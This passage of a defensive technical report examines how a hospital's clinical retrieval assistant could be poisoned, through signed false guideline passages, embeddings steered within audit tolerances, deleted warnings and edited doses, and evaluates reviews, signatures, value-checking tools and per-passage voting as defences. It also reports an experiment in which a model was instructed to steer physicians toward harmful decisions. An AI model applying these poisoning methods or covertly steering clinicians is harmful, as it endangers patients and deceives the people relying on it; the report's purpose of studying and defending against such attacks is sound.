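Feretzakis and Papaspyridis then took 30 questions that the system had answered correctly, wrote five short false passages for each, and put the passages in a package signed with the publisher's real key. The package was newer than the installed one, unexpired and compatible, so both methods accepted it.

Correct answers fell from 30 to 0. The model gave the attacker's answer to 14 questions, declined to answer 15, and gave a different wrong answer to one. In a hospital, the 15 refusals would be a visible nuisance, but the 14 false answers would look normal. Checks on the retrieved passages and on the answers stopped only one of the 14, because the false passages closely matched the questions and supported the false answers.

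The attack probably used more false passages than it needed. The 150 passages added about 16% to the collection and filled an average of 2.9 of the 3 places in the prompt. The model was also small, with 3 billion parameters, and a stronger one might have followed the false passages less often. But the number of passages and the choice of model don't affect the signature checks, which would also accept a package with a single false sentence.

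A valid signature is no evidence that a file's contents are true. If an insider changes the kidney dose before the committee approves the guideline, and nobody notices, the publishers will sign the wrong dose, and only they will be able to correct it. Any "verified" badge beside an answer should be specific, for example "text matches edition 4, approved 26 February 2026", because doctors might otherwise assume that someone has verified the dose itself.

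### Embeddings that do not match their text

Signing can also miss a changed embedding that stops the assistant from retrieving the penicillin warning for questions about belmacillin. Suppose a supplier delivers Eastmere's passages with ready-made embeddings, and someone at the supplier changes the warning's embedding before the supplier signs the package. The signature is then valid for both the passage and the embedding, and a reviewer who reads the passage finds nothing wrong.

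One proposal is to sign each embedding separately. *VectorSmuggle* (2026), a study of how attackers can hide data in embeddings, describes VectorPin, a protocol that signs an embedding together with its source text, the model that made it and the signer's key. VectorPin reports a forged signature, a changed embedding, a changed text and a wrong model as separate faults, which helps staff work out what happened. It detects tampering after signing, but doesn't help if the signer created the mismatch or if an attacker controlled the program that prepared the package.

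The hospital could instead recompute each embedding from the text and compare it with the stored one. The two will rarely be identical, because rounding varies slightly with the processor and even the batch size. The check therefore has to allow some difference, and an attacker can exploit whatever it allows. *Signed but Steerable*, a second study by Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), works out how much this helps the attacker.

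For a question q, let θ_g be the angle between the embeddings of the question and the right passage, and θ_c the angle between the question and the closest wrong passage. The angular margin is the difference:

m(q) = θ_c − θ_g

Suppose the check accepts any embedding whose cosine similarity to the recomputed one is at least τ. An attacker can then turn the wrong passage's embedding towards the question by an angle of up to arccos τ. The wrong passage takes first place if the margin is smaller than that angle. For a set of questions Q, the share exposed to the attack is

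HR(τ) = (number of questions in Q with m(q) < arccos τ) / |Q|

A tolerance of 0.999 lets an attacker turn an embedding by about 2.56 degrees (arccos 0.999), which can be enough to change which passage ranks first. In the earlier two-number example, the question about belmacillin and the dose passage had a similarity of 0.96, or an angle of 16.3 degrees. Suppose the next passage, about urine samples, has a similarity of 0.95, or 18.2 degrees. If an attacker turns the urine passage's embedding 2.56 degrees toward the question, its angle falls to 15.6 degrees and it ranks above the dose passage. A tolerance of 0.99999 allows a turn of only 0.26 degrees, which is less than the 1.9-degree gap between the two passages, so the urine passage would stay behind.

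Feretzakis and Papaspyridis calculated the exposure for thousands of questions about Wikipedia passages, using two embedding models:

| Tolerance | Angle | Exposed, BGE-M3 | Exposed, MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99999 | 0.26° | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| 0.999 | 2.56° | 24.6% | 16.8% |
| 0.99 | 8.11° | 74.9% | 54.7% |
| 0.904 | 25.31° | 100% | 98.4% |

These percentages cover only questions for which the right passage originally ranked first. Of all the questions that had an answer, a tolerance of 0.999 exposed about 19% and 12%. The percentages also apply only when the attacker knows the exact question. When the attacker knew only other questions about the same passage, exposure at 0.999 fell to 4.5% and 2.3%. Losing first place is not always harmful, since a system that retrieves five passages would often still give the model the right one.

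Hospital guidelines may have smaller margins than Wikipedia, though nobody has measured this. A store may contain adult and children's versions of the same guideline, or two editions, with nearly identical wording but different doses. An attacker needs to turn an embedding only slightly to rank the wrong version first. A hospital can calculate its exposure from its genuine embeddings and a log of past questions, without running an attack.

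The loosest tolerance in the table, 0.904, is the one needed to accept 99.9% of genuine embeddings computed with 8-bit arithmetic, which small devices often use to save time. The researchers tested this tolerance on the Raspberry Pi by adding an off-topic note stating that the requested information was unavailable. At 0.904, the note reached the model for 94% of questions, and correct answers fell from 75% to 39%. At the stricter 0.999, it reached the model for only 2%, and accuracy hardly changed. A strict tolerance therefore protects fairly well against text on another subject, but much less well against a swap between similar passages.

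Compression causes the same problem. Many vector databases replace the numbers in an embedding with short codes, each standing for the nearest of a fixed set of values. With 8-bit codes, the restored embedding differed from the original by at most about half a degree, and an audit that allowed for this difference left 2% to 15% of questions exposed. The strongest kinds of compression caused differences of 23 to 47 degrees and left nearly every question exposed. The researchers also attacked a compressed index of 57,638 documents. All 60 altered embeddings passed the audit, and the attacker's document ranked first for a quarter of the 60 target questions.

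The simplest remedy is for the hospital to discard the supplier's embeddings and compute its own from the signed text. On the Raspberry Pi this took 73 seconds for 1,745 pieces of text with the smaller model, and a laptop's graphics processor embedded the 57,638 documents in under two minutes. For most hospitals this is a trivial amount of computing. However, if the hospital discards the supplier's embeddings without checking them, nobody learns about any tampering.

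For a compressed index, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis recommend checking the codes themselves:

1. The hospital computes each embedding from the text and converts it into codes.
2. It compares its own codes with the stored ones. They must match, except where the hospital's value is so close to a boundary that rounding could have produced the neighbouring code.
3. It reports any other mismatch as possible tampering.
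4. It replaces the codes that passed with its own, so that the supplier has no influence even over the borderline ones.

With suitable settings, this check accepted every unaltered embedding in the samples tested and caught all 60 altered ones. The hospital needs a trustworthy copy of the codebook, which lists what each code represents, and should not get it from whoever supplied the codes. The signed manifest should include the codebook's hash and the embedding settings, such as the model version and the length at which the software cuts off long texts.

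These checks do not cover the links between passages that some indexes store to speed up searching. Fei and colleagues report a related problem in the graph memories of AI agents, where an untrusted change to the graph's structure can change which records the system selects, even if the records come from trusted sources. Building the whole index in-house from signed text avoids both problems. A hospital that uses a supplier's hosted index should ask who recomputes the embeddings and whether that person can also write to the index.

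In the second study, one key was enough to add a passage, but replacing or deleting one required signatures from several editors. Together with the other layered checks, this rule helped to stop all 12 attacks on the structure of an update, such as unauthorised changes. It is a good defence against edits to existing passages, but a single added document can be enough to change an answer, so new clinical guideline documents should need two signatures as well.

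The same two researchers wrote both studies, and their company develops commercial software in this area. Neither study used clinical text. The formula follows from geometry and should hold anywhere, but the exposure figures will differ between hospitals.

### Whether guideline issuers sign what they publish

Eastmere can sign its own guidelines, but the issuer's signature would be better for national guidance. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) offers its guidance through a data feed. Its guide to the feed (NICE, 2018, last updated in 2023) does not mention digital signatures or checksums.

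The feed helps keep guidance current because it can leave out withdrawn guidance and returns a "410 Gone" response for items that are no longer available. Distributors must normally refresh most stored content at least every seven days, or immediately if NICE asks. They may not alter the content, but their customers have no cryptographic way to check that they haven't.

The feed's API keys and ETags could be mistaken for signatures, but neither proves that a document came from NICE. Each user's secret API key only identifies the user to NICE. ETags are short labels that help software tell whether a page has changed since the last download, and an attacker who replaced the page could send a new ETag with it. An encrypted web connection protects the text only while it is being downloaded from NICE. An auditor who examines the stored copy six months later has nothing from NICE to check it against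 except whatever NICE publishes by then.

This matters more now that NICE's application form requires anyone who wants to use AI on its content to do so under licence through the feed. The British National Formulary comes from a separate supplier, so a product that uses both needs two feeds and should check each one. Intermediaries add another step. NICE gives the example of Elsevier, which imports the guidelines into its ClinicalKey search engine every day.

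In its 2026/27 plan, *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation*, NICE promises machine-readable guidance in separate components and a new content system with its own data feed. The plan does not mention signing, but the move to the new system would be a good time to add it.

The World Health Organization (WHO) is closer to having the infrastructure needed for signed guidelines. WHO (2026) describes a network that distributes public keys so that countries can verify one another's health certificates, such as vaccination records. It says such a network could also establish trust in "digitally signed clinical algorithms published by WHO", but does not show that WHO already signs its guidelines.

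WHO's *SMART Guidelines L3 SOP* requires machine-readable guidelines to have version numbers that help users understand when a guideline has changed and how this affects them. WHO also requires a page that lists the changes in each version. WHO's *SMART Base* offers its releases as files tagged with a version number, including an archive prepared for AI. Version numbers make rollback protection possible, but without a signature an attacker can put a higher number on a false file.

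Mastari (2026) proposes that guideline issuers run a signed, versioned channel that AI systems can query directly, supported by official registries and feeds that attest to the content. Mastari argues that language models currently strip guidance of its source, version and jurisdiction. Mastari overlooks the NICE feed in describing the present system as PDFs and web pages, but is right that a signed channel would fill a gap. *TraceGraph* proposes a record of what changed in clinical guidance, when, and on what evidence. In *Policy-Governed RAG*, Le Ray (2025) proposes attaching a signed receipt to each answer, with proof of which sources it cited. This design is untested, but the receipts could help a hospital find every answer based on an altered edition.

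The technical parts already exist, including a format for signed guidelines in IHE's trial standard. But Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found no standard for RAG that covers the source of the text and index together with version numbers, expiry and revocation. Until one exists, Eastmere can download a NICE guideline as a PDF from the website and as text from the feed, compare the recommendations, and then sign its own copy. That signature proves only what Eastmere received and approved, not what NICE published, and the comparison would miss an error that NICE's own systems had put into both versions.

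### When specialists dispute an official source

Doctors may also disagree with authentic official guidance. Suppose the invented national regulator, under new leadership, withdraws the penicillin warning for belmacillin, and the national allergy society publicly calls the change dangerous. The regulator's release has valid signatures, a higher version number and embeddings that match the text. Nobody has tampered with it, so it is not a poisoned document, and Eastmere's security staff have no grounds to block it.

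TUF resolves conflicts between two roles that may sign for the same file predictably, by giving priority to the role listed first. At Eastmere, the order of the list would be a medical decision, and the committee should make it before a dispute starts rather than leave it to whoever sets up the software.

Requiring a local signature as well would be safer, because national guidance would then reach the assistant only after Eastmere's own publishers had approved it. This would add some delay, and urgent notices would need the faster route with two people on call, but the committee would have a chance to object. For belmacillin, it could keep the warning during the dispute and have the assistant show both positions, each with its issuer and date. That seems reasonable if other antibiotics would work for patients with a penicillin allergy. If belmacillin were the only effective drug, keeping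 the warning could also harm patients, and a specialist would have to decide case by case.

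## Human review before and after a document is admitted

The two signatures on edition 4 show that two publishers at Eastmere approved it. The signatures protect patients only if the publishers, and the committee before them, read the text closely enough to notice a false dose. Reviewers can do this better than anyone who comes later, because they have time, can compare the text with the previous edition and can call the committee. A doctor with a patient waiting has a short answer and a link.

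### Reviewing a new edition

Every guideline needs a named clinical owner, a doctor or pharmacist who can explain each recommendation and who takes questions about it. When the owner submits a new edition, they should attach a list of the changes they meant to make, with a reason for each. A reviewer then compares the draft line by line with the edition in use and looks for differences that are not on the list. This is part of the comparison for an invented draft of edition 5:

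| Edition 4 | Draft of edition 5 | Owner's reason | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 mg every 8 hours for 7 days | 400 mg every 8 hours for 5 days | New trial, discussed by the committee | Reads the minutes and the trial |
| Creatinine clearance below 30 mL per minute: 400 mg every 24 hours | Creatinine clearance below 20 mL per minute: 400 mg every 24 hours | None | Stops the release and phones the owner |
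| Do not give after a severe reaction to penicillin | No such line | "Moved to the allergy policy" | Opens the allergy policy and looks for the line |

The second row changes the group of patients but neither dose. A reviewer who checked only the doses would approve it, and the 80-year-old woman with a clearance of 25 would then get three times as much belmacillin a day.

The change in the third row could be made in good faith and still cause harm. A doctor reading the guideline on paper can be expected to know the allergy policy. The assistant may retrieve the dose without the policy, so moving the warning to another document can remove it from the answer. The reviewer should ask the owner to keep the warning next to the dose even if the policy repeats it.

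Deletions are the main reason to require a comparison with edition 4. Someone who reads only the draft can question a strange dose or look it up in a drug reference. But if the penicillin line is missing, every remaining sentence is true, so the reader has nothing to question. Checking each statement in the draft against its source won't reveal the deletion either, because every remaining statement has a source. The reviewer has to go through edition 4 and find each line in the draft.

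A new guideline has no previous edition to compare it with, so Eastmere could use a template with compulsory headings for allergies, contraindications, kidney function and pregnancy. An author with nothing to report under a heading would have to write "none known". Reviewers could then see if a section had been left blank and check whether each "none known" was true.

The comparison is reliable only if the older text is correct. Reviewers should take edition 4 from the manifest, after checking its hash, because the copy in the shared folder may already contain the attacker's change. For national guidance, they should also fetch the issuer's current copy themselves and compare the draft with that. A local guideline has no outside issuer, so reviewers have to compare the draft with the committee's minutes instead. This second comparison catches a false line that entered an earlier edition and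 has been marked "unchanged" since.

If a document's owner moves a table or switches templates, comparison software may mark hundreds of differences, and a tired reviewer will start to skim. Comparing the extracted text usually gives a shorter list and also shows the reviewer any hidden text that the assistant would receive. Owners should submit layout changes separately from new medical content.

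### The second reviewer

A second person should independently review doses, contraindications, allergies, patient groups and all removed text, because a small edit there can injure a patient. Some errors, such as a reversed contraindication, are hard for even a careful reader to notice.

The two reviewers should work independently, because if one is an insider trying to approve a poisoned document, the other is the only real check. The second reviewer should receive the comparison without the first reviewer's notes, and should write down the expected dose from the source before looking at the draft. Neither reviewer should be the author or someone the author picked.

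Adding a second reviewer helps less than it would if the two reviewers' misses were unrelated, because plausible edits tend to get past both, as with the model and the pharmacist earlier. Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer misses 20% of harmful edits. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If the second reviewer instead misses 60% of what the first missed, 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% get through. Reducing misses from 20% to 12% is probably worth the time for a changed kidney dose, but it still leaves a substantial share of harmful edits undetected.

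### What hospitals already do for pumps and alerts

Hospitals have handled a similar problem with smart infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein at a programmed rate. Each pump has a drug library, which lists each drug's permitted concentrations and dose limits. *TJC Offers Tips to Boost Smart Infusion Pump Safety* explains that an entry outside the limits triggers either a hard stop, which blocks the infusion, or a soft stop, which the nurse can override. One wrong limit in the library can affect patients throughout the hospital, as one altered guideline can.

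The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American organisation that collects reports of drug errors, wrote the best-known rules for these libraries. According to the summary in NursingCenter's *Medication Safety* (2022), hospitals should:

- have an interdisciplinary team develop, test and update the library at least quarterly;
- require an independent double check of all drug entries, updates and modifications before they go live;
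- tell the people who use the pumps what has changed.

All of this applies to guidelines too. Scheduled releases also help against an attacker, because a change that appears between releases stands out. The summary doesn't mention removed entries separately, so a hospital that adopts these rules should list them separately in its own summary.

The pharmacy is usually responsible for a smart pump's drug library. *Implementation of Smart Infusion Pumps*, a review of published experience, found a pharmacist on the library team in every included study, and the pharmacy had overall responsibility in the reviewers' own case. Pharmacy Times (2024) reports that each institution sets up its own governance and that the time between updates ranges from a month to a year or longer.

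Another closely related case is clinical decision support, which here means rules in the patient-record software that show an alert when certain conditions are met, for example when a patient on a particular drug is due for a blood test. *Fighting Alert Fatigue to Improve Patient Safety and Standardization of Care* describes a group at Cleveland Clinic that includes doctors, nurses and pharmacists and reviews requests for new alerts before anyone builds them.

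Hospitals designed these controls mainly to catch honest mistakes. A double check also works against deliberate tampering, since a reviewer can spot a wrong dose without knowing why it is there. But the possibility of an attacker changes who can be trusted to choose the reviewers, keep the older editions and write the change log.

### How long faulty rules went unnoticed

Studies of decision support give some idea of what happens when a fault gets past review. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues (2017), in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, searched five years of data on 226 alerts at a hospital in Oregon and confirmed four more. Five of the eight show the pattern:

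| Alert | What went wrong | How long it lasted | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients on amiodarone, a heart drug (Boston) | The drug got a new internal code and nobody updated the rule | November 2009 to February 2013 | By chance, during a demonstration |
| Lead test for two-year-olds (Boston) | Someone added two stray conditions that always came out false | 850 days | Researchers looked at graphs of how often each alert appeared |
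| Flu vaccine before discharge (Oregon) | Staff forgot to switch the rule back on | Two winters | Researchers looked at graphs |
| Aspirin or a similar drug for heart disease (Boston) | The alert also appeared for patients already taking one | 19 days | Users complained almost at once |
| Reminders of all kinds (Boston) | A software upgrade produced about 859,000 unwanted reminders | A few days | Users complained at once |

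Users quickly reported alerts that should not have appeared, such as one suggesting a mammogram for a two-month-old boy, but faults that stopped alerts from appearing lasted for months or years. Wright and colleagues estimate that the lead-test alert failed to appear about 177,000 times, although the same alert can appear several times for one child. Nobody at the Oregon hospital had noticed any of its four faults before the study.

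A deleted penicillin warning is much more like the lead test than the mammogram. It may be even harder to find, because an alert that stops firing causes a dip on a graph, while an assistant that stops mentioning penicillin still answers as many questions as before. If an altered kidney line at Eastmere caused nine wrong decisions a week, as in the earlier invented example, it would cause almost 1,100 in 850 days.

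The lead-test investigation also shows that change logs can fail badly. Staff in Boston had to record every rule edit by hand, but the log had no entry for this rule since 2006. The software also kept an automatic log, but a bug made it impossible to reconstruct what had happened. The researchers found the two stray conditions by restoring old backup tapes and comparing the rule before and after the change, but they never learned why someone had added them.

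In Oregon, someone edited an alert in October 2010 so that a second class of drugs would also switch it off. Kassakian and colleagues could not establish a clear reason for the edit, nor could they explain nine of their 21 suspicious patterns. No one suggests that any of these edits were malicious, but a malicious one would have been just as poorly documented. Eastmere should generate the change log automatically, keep every past edition where editors can't reach it, and occasionally try to reconstruct an old change to see whether the records are good enough.

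These cases don't show how long an average fault lasts, because the researchers selected them or looked for visible anomalies. They are not isolated, however. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, collected 68 cases from 14 American sites, and mistakes in building the rule were the most common cause. *A scoping review of rule-based clinical decision support malfunctions* (2024) found 130 cases in the published literature. Wright and colleagues recommend that someone other than the person who built a rule should test it, and that staff should retest existing rules after each change. Retesting might have caught the fault in the lead-test alert, since the researchers suspect that someone opened the wrong rule by mistake.

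### The cost of careful reading

Suppose that Eastmere has 1,200 guidelines and revises each of them every two years, with two reviewers who spend 45 minutes each. These numbers are invented, but not extravagant:

- 1,200 guidelines / 2 years = 600 revisions a year
- 600 revisions × 2 reviewers × 0.75 hours = 900 hours a year
- 900 hours / 52 weeks = about 17 hours a week

That is nearly half of a full-time job, and the people who can do it are senior clinicians with other work. Circle Informatics' *Best practices for preventing CDS malfunctions* (2018) summarises a study in which experts agreed on 47 practices for keeping alerts reliable. The study describes the full list as an ideal, because not every organisation has the staff and money for it. If the two reviewers don't have time to follow a review policy, they will sign off without checking the document properly.

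The obvious saving is to review only the recommendations that have changed. If that takes 15 minutes instead of 45, the options look like this:

| Arrangement | Reviewer time per revision | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Two full reviews | 90 minutes | 17.3 |
| One full review, and one of changes and deletions | 60 minutes | 11.5 |
| Two reviews of changes and deletions only | 30 minutes | 5.8 |

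Reviewing only the changed passages is the fastest option. It saves two thirds of the time and catches a changed kidney dose as well as a full review does, perhaps better, because the reviewer has less to read. But reviewers don't check text that the comparison marks as unchanged, so in every later review they would miss a false line that entered the store before the first manifest, as well as advice that was right in edition 1 but is now out of date.

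An unchanged line can also become wrong when something else in the document changes. Suppose edition 5 raises the usual dose of belmacillin from 400 mg to 800 mg, for a good reason, and another line tells doctors to give frail patients half the usual dose. The second line now means 400 mg instead of 200 mg, even though its wording is the same. Changing a unit in a table heading or a definition in a footnote can likewise alter the meaning of dozens of other lines.

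For most guidelines, the best value seems to be the middle option, in which one reviewer reads the whole text and a second checks the changes, the deletions and any line that depends on them. For guidelines on drugs that can kill in a moderate overdose, Eastmere should pay for two full reviews. Software that compares values can do some of the searching, but a person still has to decide whether a change is right.

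The 17 hours leave out two other kinds of work. One is reviewing the existing store, which someone has to do before the first manifest. Two full reviews of 1,200 guidelines would take 1,800 hours, as much as two years of ordinary revisions. Eastmere would have to start with the guidelines for the most dangerous drugs and leave the rest for later.

Small corrections between editions also take up reviewers' time. If each guideline gets one correction every two years and two people spend 15 minutes each on it, that adds almost 6 hours a week. If typing corrections could skip review, an attacker would use that route, because changing "24" to "8" looks like one. Any edit that touches a number, a unit, a drug name or a word such as "not" should go to two people, however small it is.

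### Whether the doctor notices

If an altered guideline passes review, the doctor who reads the assistant's answer might still catch the error. Hospitals and suppliers often rely on this, with a reminder that the clinician makes the final decision, but recent experiments cast doubt on this safeguard.

The largest study, *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, October 2026), recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries to work through cases in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions. All of them knew the field. Each physician made a series of decisions about diagnosis and treatment with help from the same model under two conditions. The researchers had instructed the model to steer physicians towards correct options in one condition and harmful options in the other. The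 physicians didn't know about either instruction.

| | Helpful model | Harmful model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the harmful model, 141 reported nothing unusual about the model. The other 49 reported something unusual, but it is unclear from the published summary whether they became suspicious before or after making a harmful decision. Only two physicians reported suspecting systematic steering or manipulation. More experienced physicians had no clear advantage.

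The experiment tested steering in dialogue, not altered documents. A model that steers toward a particular decision can adapt its arguments to the physician's doubts and try again at the next step. A model that repeats an altered guideline passes on one false line and isn't steering toward any decision. The altered guideline is therefore probably less persuasive, although the hospital's name on it may make physicians trust it more. The 49% is close to the one half that the Eastmere formula assumed for the share of false answers that doctors act on, but it doesn't confirm that guess. The finding that expertise in the subject did little to help physicians notice the steering seems to apply to altered guidelines too.

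A smaller study used fixed text, which is closer to a poisoned document. *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the study from the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*. Twenty physicians in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals each read four research abstracts written by GPT-5. Half made accurate claims and half made false claims with plausible explanations. The physicians would have acted on 31 of the 40 accurate abstracts and 23 of the 40 false ones.

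The doctors did somewhat better than chance, but the study is small enough that luck could explain the gap. They also rated the accuracy of the true and false abstracts similarly, at 3.15 and 2.88. This was a survey about what the doctors intended to do, and they had no patient and no colleague to ask. They were also judging new research claims. A doctor who has prescribed a drug for twenty years may well notice a strange dose, but would have less to go on if Eastmere's committee had set the dose last spring.

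Training clinicians about AI may help, but it hasn't stopped bad advice from misleading them. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians took a 20-hour course on AI, then worked through six invented cases with optional advice from ChatGPT. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors did significantly worse than those whose advice was sound. Because everyone had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped. The trial used GPT-4o, an older model, but the researchers inserted the errors themselves, so a newer model would not have changed them.

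None of these studies included a pharmacist who checked the prescription separately. That check is more promising than asking the prescribing doctor to be more careful, but only if the pharmacist uses a different reference. A pharmacist who looks up belmacillin in the same assistant will get the same wrong dose.

### Where the citation leads

Citations are meant to make answers easy to check, and they do help doctors catch one common fault, invented references. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* reports that more than a quarter of the references models generated for questions about neurocritical care did not correspond to any real publication. These references had plausible authors and journal names, but a doctor who searched for one would find nothing.

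A citation to an altered guideline passes that test, and all the doctor has confirmed is that the assistant copied the document correctly. Whether the citation helps depends on what the attacker changed and what the link opens:

| What the attacker changed | What the doctor finds behind the link |
|---|---|
| The guideline itself | The false dose, under the genuine title |
| A warning, by deleting it | A normal page with nothing to contradict the answer |
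| Only the stored passage, and the link opens the PDF | The correct dose, if the doctor reads that far |
| Only the stored passage, and the link shows the passage | The false dose |
| The collection, by adding a false document | The false dose, under a title the doctor may not recognise |

The third row is a good reason to make links open the approved PDF at the right page instead of displaying the stored passage. For national guidance, the assistant could also link to the issuer's website, which someone who has altered Eastmere's copy cannot edit. Few doctors will open both, but a pharmacist who doubts an answer could check it in a minute.

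Local guidelines need a different safeguard, because the hospital issues them itself. For a month or two after each release, Eastmere's assistant could show recent changes beside the dose, for example "Changed on 4 May. Previously: every 24 hours." Someone who remembers the old rule would then have a reason to ask about the change. The notice should come from the archive of past editions, so that a person who edits the guideline can't also edit its history. It would not reveal a change made directly to a stored passage. Doctors will stop reading these notices if they appear on every answer, so it makes sense to limit them to changes in doses or patient groups and to removed warnings.

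### Making use of reports

Users who notice a fault often tell the wrong person or nobody. Wright and colleagues surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of clinical software at American hospitals. Twenty-four said that user reports had revealed faults in their alerts, and nine said that ongoing testing had. The survey was small and open to anyone on a mailing list. In the Boston investigation, however, users had often known about a fault while the safety leaders and software developers mostly had not.

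A report button on each answer would help if clinical staff read the reports. At Eastmere, a report about a dose should go to the guideline's owner and to a medication-safety pharmacist outside the team that wrote the guideline, in case the owner or the owner's account is the source of the problem. The same day, the pharmacist compares the answer with the approved edition and the issuer's copy. If they differ, the pharmacist suspends the guideline before looking for the explanation.

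People will rarely report missing warnings, for the same reason that nobody in Boston complained about the lead test. Pharmacists who check prescriptions are the most likely to notice one, because they see the patient's allergies next to the drug. Eastmere could ask them to record each time they stop a prescription that followed the assistant's advice. If they stopped two belmacillin prescriptions in a week, both for patients with a penicillin allergy, Eastmere would have good reason to count the lines in edition 4 to see whether a warning is missing.

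## Automatic checks on documents and answers

Software can compare every dose in the store with other sources each night, so automatic checks could take over some of the searching that tires human reviewers. However, researchers designed most of these checks to catch documents that an outsider has added, and many work by comparing a suspicious passage with genuine ones on the same subject. If someone edits a genuine document instead, there may be no genuine passage left to compare.

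### Why similarity filters miss a changed number

Some defences try to detect poisoned passages from their embeddings, dropping any passage whose embedding lies far from the others retrieved for the same question. In *RAGShield*, Patil (2026) measured how far changing a number moves an embedding, using text in the style of American government guidance. Raising a tax deduction from $22,500 to $72,500 produced an embedding with a cosine similarity of 0.9998 to the original.

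Patil tested 174 pairs of this kind with two embedding models. A filter that flagged drops in similarity of 0.05 or more would have caught none of them. With a threshold of 0.02, it would have caught one pair with the first model and three with the second. The size of the change made almost no difference, so a similarity filter is about as likely to miss a tenfold overdose as a moderate one. With the first model, changes of less than 1% and changes of more than 100% both lowered the similarity by 0.0011 on average.

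The explanation is that many embedding models represent a passage by averaging the numbers for its tokens. Suppose a passage has n tokens, the changed figure takes up t of them, and B is the most that any one token's representation can change. Then

distance moved ≤ (t / n) × B

One changed token in a passage of 200 can move the average by no more than B / 200, and B doesn't depend on how large the new figure is. The proof has a gap, because in modern embedding models a changed token also affects the representations of its neighbours, so changing t tokens can change more than t representations. The measurements are better evidence than the formula. They come from tax and benefits text, but two copies of the belmacillin guideline that differ only in "24" and "8" would probably have embeddings that are just as similar.

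### Comparing the values themselves

RAGShield, the system Patil built, reads the figures from the text and compares them directly:

1. Pattern-matching rules find every dollar amount and percentage.
2. More rules attach a subject, a qualifier and a unit, such as "standard deduction", "single filer" and "dollars". If a sentence names no subject, the software normally takes it from an earlier sentence.
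3. The software looks for the same item in a register of values from other passages. It flags the new value if no other source agrees with it, even if there is only one other source.
4. A separate check flags changes at unexpected times. American tax figures for the coming year appear in October or November, so a change in April would be suspicious.

Patil built a store of 2,742 passages from five tax publications and altered values in 430 ways. RAGShield flagged all 430 alterations, while a filter based on embeddings missed 82% of them. RAGShield adds about 8 milliseconds per question.

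The perfect score covers only part of the store. Of the 199 distinct items with a value, Patil altered only the 86 that appeared in at least two passages. The other 113 had no second passage to contradict a false value. For some of the 86, the second passage may have been another section of the same publication, which an insider could edit just as easily.

The false-alarm test was also too easy, because its 100 Wikipedia passages contained no government figures for the software to flag. In a small test on government-style text, the software found all 25 values it should have, plus 5 it should have ignored. Patil did not measure how often such errors lead to alarms about genuine guidelines, which a hospital would need to know.

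The patterns also miss numbers written as words and values expressed as a percentage of another value. Patil tested 139 disguised values, and the software missed 43, all because it failed to extract them. Genuine guidelines also contain many expressions like "twice daily", "half the usual dose" and "reduce by a third".

### What the software would have to extract from a guideline

Patil suggests drug doses as another use for the method but has not tested it. A dose is harder to extract than a tax deduction because it has more parts. For the kidney line in Eastmere's invented guideline, they would be:

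| Part | Approved edition 4 | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Belmacillin | Belmacillin |
| Patients | Creatinine clearance below 30 mL per minute | Creatinine clearance below 30 mL per minute |
| Amount | 400 mg | 400 mg |
| Interval | 24 hours | 8 hours |
| Total per day | 400 × 24 / 24 = 400 mg | 400 × 24 / 8 = 1,200 mg |

A program that extracted only milligrams would find 400 in both versions, so the check has to calculate the daily total or at least compare the dosing intervals.

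The program could also miss changes to the patient group. If someone lowers the kidney limit from 30 to 20, the program may treat "belmacillin below 20" as a new item, find nothing to compare it with, and label it unverified instead of suspicious. It therefore needs to compare the limits as values too. A deleted allergy warning leaves no value to extract, so the program, like the human reviewers, has to start its comparison from the last approved edition.

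The other sources could be the pharmacy's drug list, a national drug reference, and any other local guideline that repeats the dose. If Eastmere's committee set the dose itself and no other source repeats it, the check can only compare it with the previous edition. That comparison would also flag every legitimate change, which is acceptable at intake because a flag only sends the change to the two reviewers. Hospitals have no equivalent of the tax calendar, but they can use the simpler rule that a value should change only when the committee has submitted a new edition.

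Local doses sometimes differ from national ones on purpose. If the national reference gave 400 mg every 12 hours, the software would flag Eastmere's 24-hour interval every night until staff ignored the alarm. A pharmacist should be able to record the difference as accepted, with a reason. The exception should cover only that exact value, so that a later change to 8 hours raises a new alarm.

RAGShield replaces a flagged passage with the most trusted passage that contains the majority value. This may work for tax deductions, where one figure is correct for everyone. In a hospital, it could override the committee's decision without anyone noticing, so it would be safer for the assistant to leave the dose out of its answer and alert a pharmacist.

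### Asking each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which gives the model each passage, or each small group of passages, in a separate prompt instead of putting them all in one. A false passage can then spoil only one of the answers that the software combines.

With multiple-choice questions, this can be a simple vote. Suppose an attacker has planted one of the ten passages the system retrieves. If the most common answer from the nine genuine passages leads the next by more than one vote, the attacker cannot change the result, whatever the planted passage contains. In general, the lead has to be larger than the number of planted passages. This guarantee is mathematical, so it also holds against new kinds of attack.

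Written answers are harder to count because different wordings, such as "every 24 hours" and "once a day", can mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG collects the keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear often enough, and asks the model to write a final answer from the keywords alone. On the RealtimeQA question set, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. It could guarantee a correct answer for 38% of the questions. In tests with actual attacks, it reduced the attacks' success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

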